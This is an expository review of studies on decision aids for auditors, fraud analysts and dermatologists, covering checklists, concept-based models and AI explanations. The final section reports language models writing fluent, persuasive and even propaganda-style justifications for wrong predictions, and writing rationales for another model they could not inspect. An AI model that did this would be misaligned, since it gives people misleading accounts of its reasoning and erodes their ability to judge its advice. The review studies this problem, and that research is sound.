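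### Checklists that did not help

In an experiment published in 1989, Pincus asked 137 auditors to judge the risk of fraud at a company. Only some filled in a red-flags questionnaire. The company was fraudulent in one version of the case and honest in the other. Two later summaries disagree about the result. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, reports that the questionnaire made no difference for the honest company and led auditors to rate the fraudulent one as less risky. Chui reports no difference for the fraudulent company and higher risk ratings for the honest one. In both summaries, the questionnaire made judgements worse in one version of the case and did not improve them in the other.

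Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud. According to Chui, the company was Bausch and Lomb, which had recorded fictitious sales in 1993. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one. Auditors given a standard audit program, a ready-made list of tests, planned less effective tests, judged against an expert panel's benchmark. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more likely to call in a fraud specialist, so a checklist that lowers the rating could also make auditors less likely to consult one.

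Every auditor in this experiment saw a fraudulent company, so a lower rating always counted as worse. The checklist may have made auditors less able to recognise fraud, or less suspicious of companies in general. Distinguishing these explanations would have required an honest company as well.

### Diluting the evidence

Wood suspected that checklists make auditors more prone to dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. In theory, an irrelevant fact should have no effect. Each new fact changes the odds of fraud as follows:

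new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact at a fraudulent company ÷ chance of the fact at an honest company)

If fraudulent and honest companies are equally likely to cancel a staff holiday, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

People may instead judge by resemblance, comparing the company with their picture of a typical fraud and treating anything that doesn't match as a sign of honesty. In an invented example, an auditor knows four facts about a company, three of which match the picture. The auditor then learns six irrelevant facts. Only three in ten now match, so the company looks less suspicious. A list of red flags provides such a picture, so Wood expected it to encourage this kind of matching.

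Wood tested this with 140 auditors who averaged just over three years' experience. They read about a fictional textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held most of the board seats. In the low-risk version, managers received plain salaries and most directors were outsiders. Some auditors also read six facts that experienced colleagues had judged irrelevant, such as a fall in the company's property taxes. Half of the groups had a checklist of 19 yes-or-no questions about red flags.

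| Company | Checklist | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant facts | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Low risk | No | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |
| High risk | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| High risk | No | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |

On average, irrelevant facts lowered ratings by 0.63 points among auditors with the checklist and raised them by 0.15 among those without it. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement, but the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. The difference also depends heavily on the last row, where irrelevant facts made auditors without a checklist more suspicious. Wood's theory doesn't predict this, and it may be chance, as each of those two groups had just 15 people.

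The averages also make it hard to call the checklist harmful. When auditors saw only relevant facts, those with the checklist rated the high-risk company almost a point higher than those without it. Adding irrelevant facts lowered the checklist group's rating to about the same level as the other group's (6.50 and 6.60). Checklist users were also, if anything, better at telling the risky company from the safer one. With only relevant facts, their ratings of the two companies differed by 1.42 points, compared with 0.46 for auditors without the checklist. With both kinds of facts, the gaps were 1.68 and 1.23. Wood did not test this difference between the groups, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that it could be due to chance.

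Wood suggests that less experienced auditors should fill in the checklist and leave the judgement to a manager, because earlier research by Shelton found no dilution among managers and partners. Alternatively, a formula could turn the answers into a rating. It would ignore irrelevant facts but also miss any sign of fraud not on the list.

### A single cue for experienced auditors

Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, told auditors about just one sign of deception. They recruited 31 audit professionals with an average of 24 years' experience. Each read, and in some cases also heard, excerpts from four conference calls in which chief executives answered financial analysts' questions. The excerpts came from a pool of ten companies, five of which had later corrected the accounts under discussion and had faced a finding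 of fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The auditors knew that half of the companies were fraudulent, and decided whether fraud was likely at each company they reviewed.

The researchers told a random half of the auditors that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying something one knows is untrue, had helped detect deception in such calls. They did not explain how to recognise this discomfort.

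| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies judged fraudulent | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies judged fraudulent | 17% | 28% |
| Fraud-related sentences marked as suspicious | 21% | 32% |
| Other sentences marked as suspicious | 16% | 15% |

Auditors with the cue caught many more of the frauds. They also accused more honest companies, although that increase was not statistically significant, so part of the effect may be a general rise in suspicion. But they were also better at finding where the problem was. The researchers had identified which sentences in the fraudulent companies' calls concerned the subject of the fraud, and auditors with the cue marked more of these sentences and no more of the others. An auditor who knows that the problem lies in, say, the sales figures can test them.

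Far fewer than half of real companies are fraudulent. Suppose 50 companies in 1,000 are, and auditors behave as they did in the experiment. With the cue, they would catch 13 or 14 more frauds but wrongly accuse about 105 more honest companies, and their accuracy would fall from about 81% to 72%. That may be worthwhile if an accusation only leads to a few more tests and a missed fraud leads to a collapse like Enron's. It would not be if the audit firm lost a client with each accusation.

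The choice of calls probably helped too. Earlier work had used software to measure signs of dissonance in the executives' voices. Hobson and colleagues chose eight of the ten calls so that the fraudulent executives had higher readings than the others, and two that showed the opposite pattern. The cue was therefore more reliable in the experiment than it would be across all companies.

### Why a list and a cue might work differently

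No experiment has compared a checklist with a single cue on the same cases. The auditors in the checklist experiments mostly had less experience, and they rated written descriptions of a company instead of listening for deception. Any explanation of the different results is therefore conjecture, but the studies offer several.

A checklist produces reassuring answers as well as alarming ones. If an auditor ticks "yes" three times and "no" sixteen times, the page looks mostly clean, even if the three signs are serious. A cue doesn't produce this tally of reassuring answers. Pincus similarly suggested that auditors without a questionnaire concentrated on the bad signs, while those with one also weighed neutral and positive signs. Pincus also thought questionnaire users might have considered fewer relevant facts overall, which could happen if they stopped looking once they had answered every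 question.

A cue may also correct a particular bias. Hobson and colleagues argue that experienced auditors learn to avoid false accusations, which bring extra work, strained relations with the client and sometimes a worse performance review. They become good at explaining away suspicious signs, often without noticing. Telling them that an executive's discomfort is a sign of deception makes that discomfort harder to dismiss.

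On this account, the cue helps people use knowledge they already have. Hobson and colleagues tried the same instruction on audit students, who recognised 47% of the fraudulent companies with it and 50% without it. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to help novices with a short alert. The café loan alert in the lending example included a question that the novice could answer from the application form. "Listen for discomfort", however, directs an expert to the right evidence but gives a novice no way to interpret it.

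How a checklist groups its red flags may matter more than its length. Chui describes a working paper in which Rose and colleagues rearranged the red flags from SAS No. 99 in the way fraud specialists group them, for example by putting together signs that managers are pressuring their auditors. Auditors who used the new arrangement gave risk ratings similar to the specialists'. But the case was again high-risk, and Chui points out that specialists may simply rate every company as riskier.

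### From fraud rules to a model's vocabulary

In payment fraud detection, software applies the rules, so people don't have to fill in a checklist. At an online shop that uses such a system, the software first checks each payment against rules written by experts, such as whether the customer has tried several different cards in the past week. A machine learning model then gives the payment a risk score. The system automatically approves payments with low scores, rejects those with high scores, and sends the uncertain cases to a human analyst.

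Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, used rules like these to build a model that explains its predictions in analysts' own terms. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company in Portugal. The researchers argue that feature importance is too technical for analysts, who think in broader patterns such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history". To learn such concepts, a model needs many payments labelled with them, and labelling millions by hand would be far too expensive.

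The researchers therefore used the existing rules to label past payments. With experienced analysts, they drew up a list of concepts and made about 300 links between rules and concepts, which specialists checked. The rule about trying several cards, for example, is linked to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", so a program gave both labels to every past payment that had triggered it. This technique, known as distant supervision, produced labels for 9.3 million payments, about 2% of them fraudulent.

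They then trained a neural network that first estimates the concepts and then computes the risk of fraud from them. Training reduces the sum of the errors in the concepts and in the fraud decision. Balayan and colleagues warn that the network doesn't necessarily use a concept in the sense its name suggests. Because training also adjusts the concept estimates to improve the fraud decision, the estimate for "suspicious email" could end up reflecting something else.

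Finally, three fraud analysts labelled 1,561 payments by hand. The researchers used 1,000 of these to adjust the model, a stage they call human teaching, and kept 561 to test it. They measured how well the model detected each concept by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a payment with the concept than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows four of the twelve concepts and the average for all twelve.

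| Concept | Tested on rule labels | Tested on analysts' labels | Analysts' labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The model learned to imitate the rules well, but its concepts matched the analysts' labels barely better than chance. Rules that experts write in advance are evidently a poor substitute for their judgement of a particular payment. Teaching helped on average, but four concepts still scored below 0.5. Three of them were the reassuring concepts "good customer history", "nothing suspicious" and "all details match". The researchers had noticed that few rules described honest behaviour, because experts had written them to catch fraud. An analyst who trusted the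 model's labels could approve a fraudulent payment because it was labelled "good customer history", even though another analyst would have disagreed with that label.

The researchers measured fraud detection by the share of frauds a model caught when it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine payments. Their chosen model caught 22.8%. The best version of a simpler network, which estimated the concepts and the fraud risk side by side, caught about 20%.

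All these figures describe the model. The analysts labelled payments for it, but Balayan and colleagues did not test whether its concepts helped anyone decide, and left the question of its usefulness to future work. Developers have also built experts' concepts into medical models, including one for skin cancer.

### What explanations added for fraud analysts

Researchers from Feedzai also ran two tests of feature-importance explanations on three professional analysts. In the first (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*), the analysts judged 62% of payments correctly when they saw only the payment data, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and between 57% and 60% when they saw an explanation of the score as well. The drop with the score was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08), and the partial recovery with explanations was not significant.

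They had also selected the payments so that half were fraudulent. The analysts were used to far fewer frauds and kept approving most payments, so they missed at least 64% of the frauds in every condition.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The analysts judged 500 payments in each of seven conditions: the data alone, the data and score, and the data and score with each of five explanations. Three explanations came from standard methods for calculating feature importance (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) and showed the six most important features in red or green. The other two were placebos,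 one with randomly chosen features and one with obviously useless features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

**Counting the money.** The main outcome was Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue that wrong decisions lose as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers assumed that a genuine customer who pays $100 now will spend another $300 later. If the analyst blocks the payment, the shop loses half of the present sale on average and a tenth of the future ones, or $80 in all. If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment of $100, the shop loses $300, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. With B for the value of genuine payments blocked, M for the value of frauds missed and G for the value of all genuine payments,

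Percent Dollar Regret = (0.8B + 3M) ÷ 4G.

A fraud analyst can make more correct decisions and still lose more money. If 15 of 100 payments are fraudulent and each payment is $100, an analyst who blocks ten genuine payments and misses eight frauds is right 82% of the time and loses $3,200 of a possible $34,000, or 9.4%. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but loses 13.2%.

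| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 77% | 49% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82% | 49% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 82% | 38% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 81% | 41% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83% | 39% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 83% | 39% | 1.2% |
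| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81% | 30% | 1.6% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce the revenue lost, because they caught no more of the frauds. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from passing fewer payments to a senior colleague, each of which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes.

Adding explanations to the data and score did not significantly change accuracy or revenue, and it slowed the analysts down. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision for 27% to 36% of payments with a real explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone, and they rated the information more highly. Their confidence fell with the placebos, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but they performed about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations.

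The experiment is less able to rule out harm. With every kind of explanation, the analysts caught a smaller share of frauds than with the score alone. None of these differences was significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a drop of ten percentage points means seven or eight more missed frauds. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, so practice may have made them quicker in the later ones. The researchers did not measure over-reliance, because a risk score is not a yes-or-no recommendation. All the scores came from the narrow middle band where the model was unsure, so they gave the analysts little clear advice to follow or reject.

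Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that small design choices can reverse a result. The score seemed to make the same three people less accurate in the first experiment, but it made them more accurate in the second. The researchers changed several things between the experiments, so nobody can say which change was responsible.

### The untested step

No published experiment appears to have tested whether concepts drawn from expert rules improve fraud analysts' decisions. Balayan and colleagues built such concepts but didn't test their effect on decisions, and the two experiments with analysts tested explanations that contained no expert rules. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) revisits the 2022 experiment with algorithms trained to stand in for the analysts. Such a simulation can help researchers pick out promising explanations before a study with people, but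 it can't show whether a busy analyst will use them.

In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the analysts asked for something close to expert rules: explanations they could check against other parts of the data and compare with their team's usual reasons for a decision. One analyst had worked faster by no longer reading explanations that made no sense, while another had double-checked them all. Familiar concepts might save the second analyst time, but if they were as unreliable as "good customer history" was in Balayan and colleagues' test, the first would probably ignore them too.

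The closest later result comes from computer security, where analysts investigate alerts about possible break-ins. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant that directs people to the relevant features of an alert. Accuracy was 65.4% without the assistant and 86.5% when the assistant gave its guidance once. Much of the gain came from false alarms, which no participants recognised without help and 53.8% recognised with it. In a third condition, participants described seeing two versions of the assistant, one with all the features and one with only the relevant ones. They became unsure which to believe, and their accuracy was again 65.4%. This fits the idea that pointing people to a few relevant facts helps more than giving them a full list. However, the study was small (the percentages match 13 people judging four alerts in each condition), and participants always saw the third condition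 last.

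## Skin cancer diagnosis with explanations in dermatologists' terms

Like the fraud-detection model, one skin cancer system explains its predictions with experts' concepts. It names the criteria behind each diagnosis and outlines where they appear on the skin. In a 2024 study with 116 clinicians, these explanations raised trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the AI's diagnosis alone. In a 2025 study with 76 dermatologists, accuracy improved slightly. Everyone in both studies saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the gain.

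### A diagnosis built from criteria

Melanoma causes most skin cancer deaths, and early melanoma can look much like a nevus, or mole. AI models can help tell the two apart in magnified photographs, but the usual explanation of a model's diagnosis is a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, argue that a heatmap doesn't show why those areas mattered. A dermatologist who finds a familiar sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it, even though the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark.

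Their system names the diagnostic criteria it has found. The researchers compiled ten for melanoma, such as grey patterns, white lines and black dots near the edge, and eight for nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour. They took the criteria from established diagnostic methods, and a panel of dermatologists approved the list.

Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. They already knew from the biopsy whether each lesion was a melanoma. They had to choose the criteria that explained the diagnosis and outline where each one appeared. At least two dermatologists annotated each lesion, and the researchers kept every criterion that any of them chose. The labels therefore show how experts explained a diagnosis they already knew, which may differ from what they would have noticed without knowing it.

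A neural network learned to detect the criteria in new images. A fixed rule then labels an image melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria, and nevus otherwise. The researchers chose two because this gave the best balance between detecting melanomas and recognizing nevi. The rule also resembles dermatologists' seven-point checklist, which at its usual threshold requires at least two melanoma criteria.

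During training, the network minimised

L = L_C + 10 L_A,

where L_C is its error in detecting the criteria and L_A measures how poorly the areas that influenced it matched the dermatologists' outlines. This discouraged it from using marks on the surrounding skin. Points inside the lesion influenced the trained network about 36 times as much as points outside, compared with four times for a standard network. The two were about equally accurate.

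In a hypothetical case, the system diagnoses melanoma because it detects grey patterns and black dots near the lesion's edge. The dermatologist checks the outlined areas and sees that the dots are only hairs. That leaves only the grey patterns, and under the system's rule a lesion with just that one criterion is a nevus. The dermatologist could not have made this check with a heatmap.

Some of the expert knowledge in the system was weak. One criterion for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", which in effect means a mole that looks like a melanoma. A single annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with it.

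Clinicians also often disagreed with each other about the criteria. Chanda and colleagues scored the overlap between two lists of criteria from 0 to 1, as twice the number of shared criteria divided by the total length of both lists. Two clinicians who each chose three criteria and shared one would score 0.33. The average was 0.28 between pairs of clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the system. The researchers call this strong alignment, but both averages are low, and they show only that the system agreed with clinicians about as much as clinicians agreed with each other.

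### Balanced accuracy

About 22% of the lesions in the annotated images were melanomas. A doctor who called every lesion a nevus would be right 78% of the time and miss every melanoma. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of melanomas recognised + share of nevi recognised) ÷ 2.

A doctor who calls every lesion a nevus scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses. A doctor who recognises 80% of the melanomas and 60% of the nevi scores 70%.

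The measure gives both shares equal weight, although a missed melanoma can be fatal and the needless removal of a mole usually is not. Clinicians in the 2024 study could also answer "nevus (excise)", meaning they thought the lesion was a mole but would remove it. The researchers counted this answer as a nevus, so a clinician who gave it for a melanoma got no credit, even though removing the lesion would have been the right treatment.

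### Three rounds with 116 clinicians

The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 15 images, made up of seven melanomas, seven nevi and a repeat of one of them. In the first round, they diagnosed the images without AI, picked criteria from the list and outlined them. In the second, they saw the same images with the AI's diagnosis, and in the third, they also saw its criteria and outlines. At least two weeks separated the rounds, and the researchers did not tell participants that the images were the same. Seven of the 116 participants came from a pilot study and skipped the first round.

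| | Alone | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the AI (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis raised balanced accuracy by about six points. The explanations added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Between the second and third rounds, 52 clinicians improved, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

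**Confidence and trust.** Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both highly significant. The average ratings in the table, which combine their figures for certain and uncertain predictions, rose by only about 3.5%. The figures probably differ because the researchers averaged the percentage change on each image. If a rating doubles from 4 to 8 on one image and falls from 8 to 4 on another, the average change is +25%, although the average rating is the same. Trust did increase, but by about a quarter of a point.

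Clinicians' trust also did not rise with the AI's certainty. The explanations described either "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of a criterion, but average trust in the third round was 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw its criteria (p = 0.009). Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.126), and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 1-point fall to an 11-point rise. Agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%, assuming the AI was right on 81% of the images, which was its balanced accuracy in testing. Both kinds of agreement rose, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts, but the changes are too small to show whether the hypothesis is right.

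The clinicians would have been more accurate if they had followed every AI diagnosis, since they rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Rejecting correct diagnoses lowered their accuracy more than accepting wrong ones did, and the explanations hardly reduced how often they rejected correct diagnoses.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, tended to gain more from the explanations, although the correlation was weak (0.2, p = 0.03). Those who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained more from the explanations than from the plain AI. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group with the plain AI, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. This pattern fits the checking hypothesis, because a criterion is useful only to someone who can recognise it. But that group's decline may partly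 reflect chance, since the group that scores highest in one round tends to score lower in the next.

### A second clinician instead of an explanation

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed these diagnoses to test a different way of using the AI. A clinician and the AI judge the image separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician who has not seen the AI's diagnosis decides. The researchers simulated this by pairing clinicians' first-round answers. The method was about three percentage points more accurate than giving clinicians the AI's advice. Explaining the advice brought no improvement.

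The advantage comes from how people handle disagreement between a person and the AI. Across ten datasets from medicine and other fields, Berger and colleagues found that people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. A second person who judged the case independently sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, independent judges rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people whose own first answer was correct. The AI was right often enough for the first effect to outweigh the second.

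If p is a clinician's accuracy and a is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap.

The terms cover cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right, where only the first clinician is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second clinician must also be right. With p = 66.2% and a = 81%, the result is 80%, nearly eight points higher than clinicians' accuracy with the AI's advice. The actual gain was much smaller, probably because clinicians and the AI tend to struggle with the same lesions. The method also needs a second clinician whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in at least a fifth of the cases in every dataset.

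### An eye-tracking study finds a gain

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a modified system on 76 dermatologists while recording their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its diagnosis and explanation. The study did not include a round without AI.

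Dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Each diagnosed 16 images, so one more correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points. The average gain of 2.8 points is therefore less than half an image per person, or about 34 more correct diagnoses out of 1,216.

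The researchers tracked 51 dermatologists with webcams and 25 with a more precise device. The gain was 3.2 points in the webcam group (p = 0.018) and 2.3 in the device group (p = 0.31). The gains are similar, and the device group may have been too small for its gain to reach statistical significance.

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists using the plain AI made an average of 19.6 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) when they disagreed with its diagnosis and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. This suggests that disagreement made them look more closely, but difficult lesions could also have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. The counts cover each case as a whole, so they do not show how much attention dermatologists paid to the criteria. The article also does not report agreement with right and wrong diagnoses separately,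 so the higher accuracy could come from better checking or from following the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### Why the results differ

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from explanations | 0.9 points (p = 0.34) | 2.8 points (p = 0.013) |
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| AI's balanced accuracy in testing | 81% | 86.5% |
| How the AI reached a diagnosis | Counted melanoma criteria | Predicted it separately from the criteria |
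| Other tasks | Rated confidence and trust | None |
| Times most participants had already seen the images before the plain AI round | Once | Never |

The difference between the two results may be due to chance. The gains differ by 1.9 points, and the margin of error on that difference, estimated roughly from the p-values, is nearly three points either way. Both studies are compatible with a gain of one or two points.

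Dermatologists had the AI's diagnosis in both rounds, so a more accurate AI does not by itself explain a gain between rounds. But the more accurate the AI is, the more dermatologists benefit from following its advice more often, even if the explanations only persuade them to do so.

The researchers also changed how the system reached its diagnosis. They wanted to train it on images without annotated criteria, so they gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria. The system no longer reaches a diagnosis by counting criteria. If a dermatologist sees that a criterion the system reported is absent, the explanation is wrong, but the diagnosis may rest on something else. The study that found a gain used this version, in which the advice is less closely tied to the expert criteria.

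Even a model that computes its diagnosis from the criteria may weigh them differently from a clinician. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 dermatology clinicians ten images and a model that estimated 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale". Clinicians could correct a feature with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed. Seven of them made 93 adjustments in total, but only 14 changed the diagnosis. The adjustments generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the features, though the model's diagnoses did not improve correspondingly.

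The model was right on 70% of these images. The clinicians agreed with its initial diagnosis 77.5% of the time and were correct 78.3% of the time, which implies that they followed about 90% of its correct diagnoses and half of its wrong ones. Furby and colleagues see signs of over-trust among clinicians who made no adjustments. But clinicians probably used the sliders when they already doubted a diagnosis, and the study had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

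Chanda and colleagues suggest that the 2025 explanations were easier to use because they showed only the criterion the system was most confident about, which was also more likely to be correct. They say the earlier version showed every criterion it detected, including doubtful ones. According to the 2024 article, however, that version explained each confident finding separately and showed a doubtful one only when there were no confident ones, so the difference between the two displays was smaller. Participants in 2025 also had no ratings to fill in, which may have left them more attention for the lesion.

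The researchers offered participants in both studies credit as collaborators, and more than 30 names appear in both articles. Many of the dermatologists in the 2025 study had therefore probably used the earlier system and applied the same list of criteria in the first round of the 2024 study. If explanations help those who know the criteria well, as the 2024 results by experience suggest, this group was well placed to benefit. In 2025 the researchers found no link between years of practice and how much participants gained, but in 2024 they had measured experience by how often clinicians said they used dermoscopy.

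Every participant in both studies saw the plain AI before the explanations. If explanations improve accuracy by E points and a further round of practice improves it by T points, the measured gain is E + T, and the results can't separate the two. If half of the participants saw the explanations first, the measured gain from explanations would be E − T in that half and E + T in the other, which averages to E.

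Researchers call this remedy counterbalancing. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) examined 68 radiology experiments in which memory of an image could have influenced a later reading. Of these, 22 used counterbalancing, while in 15 all participants saw at least one condition in the same position.

Chanda and colleagues argue in the 2025 article that doctors remember few medical images, and the two rounds of their study were three weeks apart on average. The studies that Haygood and colleagues cite found memory only slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and no conscious memory after 50 days. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. But practice can help even people who remember none of the images, for example by making them familiar with the task or the AI's typical mistakes. Chanda and colleagues also note that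 dermatologists may have been more diligent in one round than the other.

The order could also help explain why only the 2025 study found a gain. Most participants in the 2024 study had already diagnosed the images once before they saw the plain AI, so some of the benefit of practice had come earlier. In the 2025 study, the plain AI round was participants' first attempt. If practice helps most between the first and second attempts, it would have added more to the explanations' results in 2025 than in 2024. Practice would still have favoured the explanations in 2024, so their small effect on accuracy in that study is stronger evidence that they do little to improve it.

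### An expert's verdict beside the AI's advice

The skin cancer system shows experts' criteria but not whether an expert agrees with the diagnosis. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an expert's verdict without expert criteria in *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System*. Twenty university students played patients with a chronic disease and read about their supposed test results and recent activities. A simulated AI then recommended a dose of medicine, and the students decided whether to follow it.

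The explanation took one of four forms: plain language, a counterfactual, a similar case or a probability. A medical expert supported the recommendation, opposed it or gave no opinion. Each student made three decisions under each of the 12 combinations, in an order that varied between students.

| Expert's opinion | Recommendations followed | Average trust | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
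| Supports the AI | 96% | 5.79 | 7.1 |
| None | 76% | 5.19 | 6.8 |
| Opposes the AI | 64% | 5.04 | 9.3 |

Support from the expert significantly raised both compliance and trust. Opposition lowered both by a smaller amount, and Tao and colleagues do not report either drop as significant. Students took longer when the expert and the AI disagreed, but still followed the AI in nearly two-thirds of these cases. The dermatologists similarly looked longer at lesions where they disagreed with the AI.

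The form of the explanation mattered less. Students trusted counterfactual explanations more than plain-language ones (5.60 versus 5.03) but took longer to consider them (9.5 seconds versus 6.8). The form affected compliance only when there was no expert opinion, so students who had one seem to have given little weight to how the AI's advice was explained.

Tao and colleagues describe compliance and decision time as task performance, but neither shows whether the students chose the right dose. Following 96% of the recommendations would be excellent if the expert supported only correct ones, but dangerous if the expert supported them all, including the wrong ones. To test whether the expert's opinion improved decisions, the researchers would have needed to score each dose as right or wrong and include cases where the expert was wrong.

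## Reasons written by language models instead of experts

The skin cancer researchers needed 14 dermatologists to label the images their system learned its criteria from. A language model such as ChatGPT can write reasons for a prediction in seconds, without experts. These reasons are fluent and refer to the details of the case, but the model can write them just as easily for a wrong prediction.

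### Reasons that fit any prediction

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a 28-year-old American manager earned more than $108,000 a year. It answered yes, although she worked only 28 hours a week. When they asked for an explanation, GPT-4o wrote that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. When they asked for a persuasive style, it wrote that short hours could imply a high hourly wage, and when they asked for propaganda, it called her hours "a strategic choice".

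An expert rule that part-time workers rarely earn this much would have counted against the prediction. Experts write such a rule before anyone sees the case, so it can conflict with what the AI predicts. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 cases, and an expert rule agrees with 56 of the right predictions and 15 of the wrong ones. When the rule agrees, the prediction is right 79% of the time (56 of 71). When it disagrees, the prediction is right 48% of the time (14 of 29). If a language model writes a supporting argument for every prediction, a prediction that comes with an argument is still right 70% of the time. Readers can then learn only from the quality of the argument, and a novice may not know enough about managers' pay to notice that the point about hours is strained.

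Athena's designers used language models to help gather the chat system's arguments, but these were closer to fixed rules, since the same arguments were available whatever the system predicted. Generated text has an advantage over both because it can handle exceptions that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

### GPT-4 explains another model's predictions

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The model was wrong on 24% of the income cases and 38% of the reoffending cases. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each feature might have contributed to the prediction.

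GPT-4 had no access to the random forest's workings. The researchers asked it how the features could support the prediction, and told it that the study aimed at "enhancing human trust in AI system advice". When they had GPT-4 make the predictions itself, it was less accurate than the random forest it was explaining, getting only 59% of the income cases and 56% of the reoffending cases right.

In the first experiment, 134 people judged incomes and 150 judged reoffending. Each person made 15 decisions. One group saw only the prediction, another also saw all of GPT-4's analyses at once, and a third saw them one at a time in random order. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task. Each group had only 40 to 61 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

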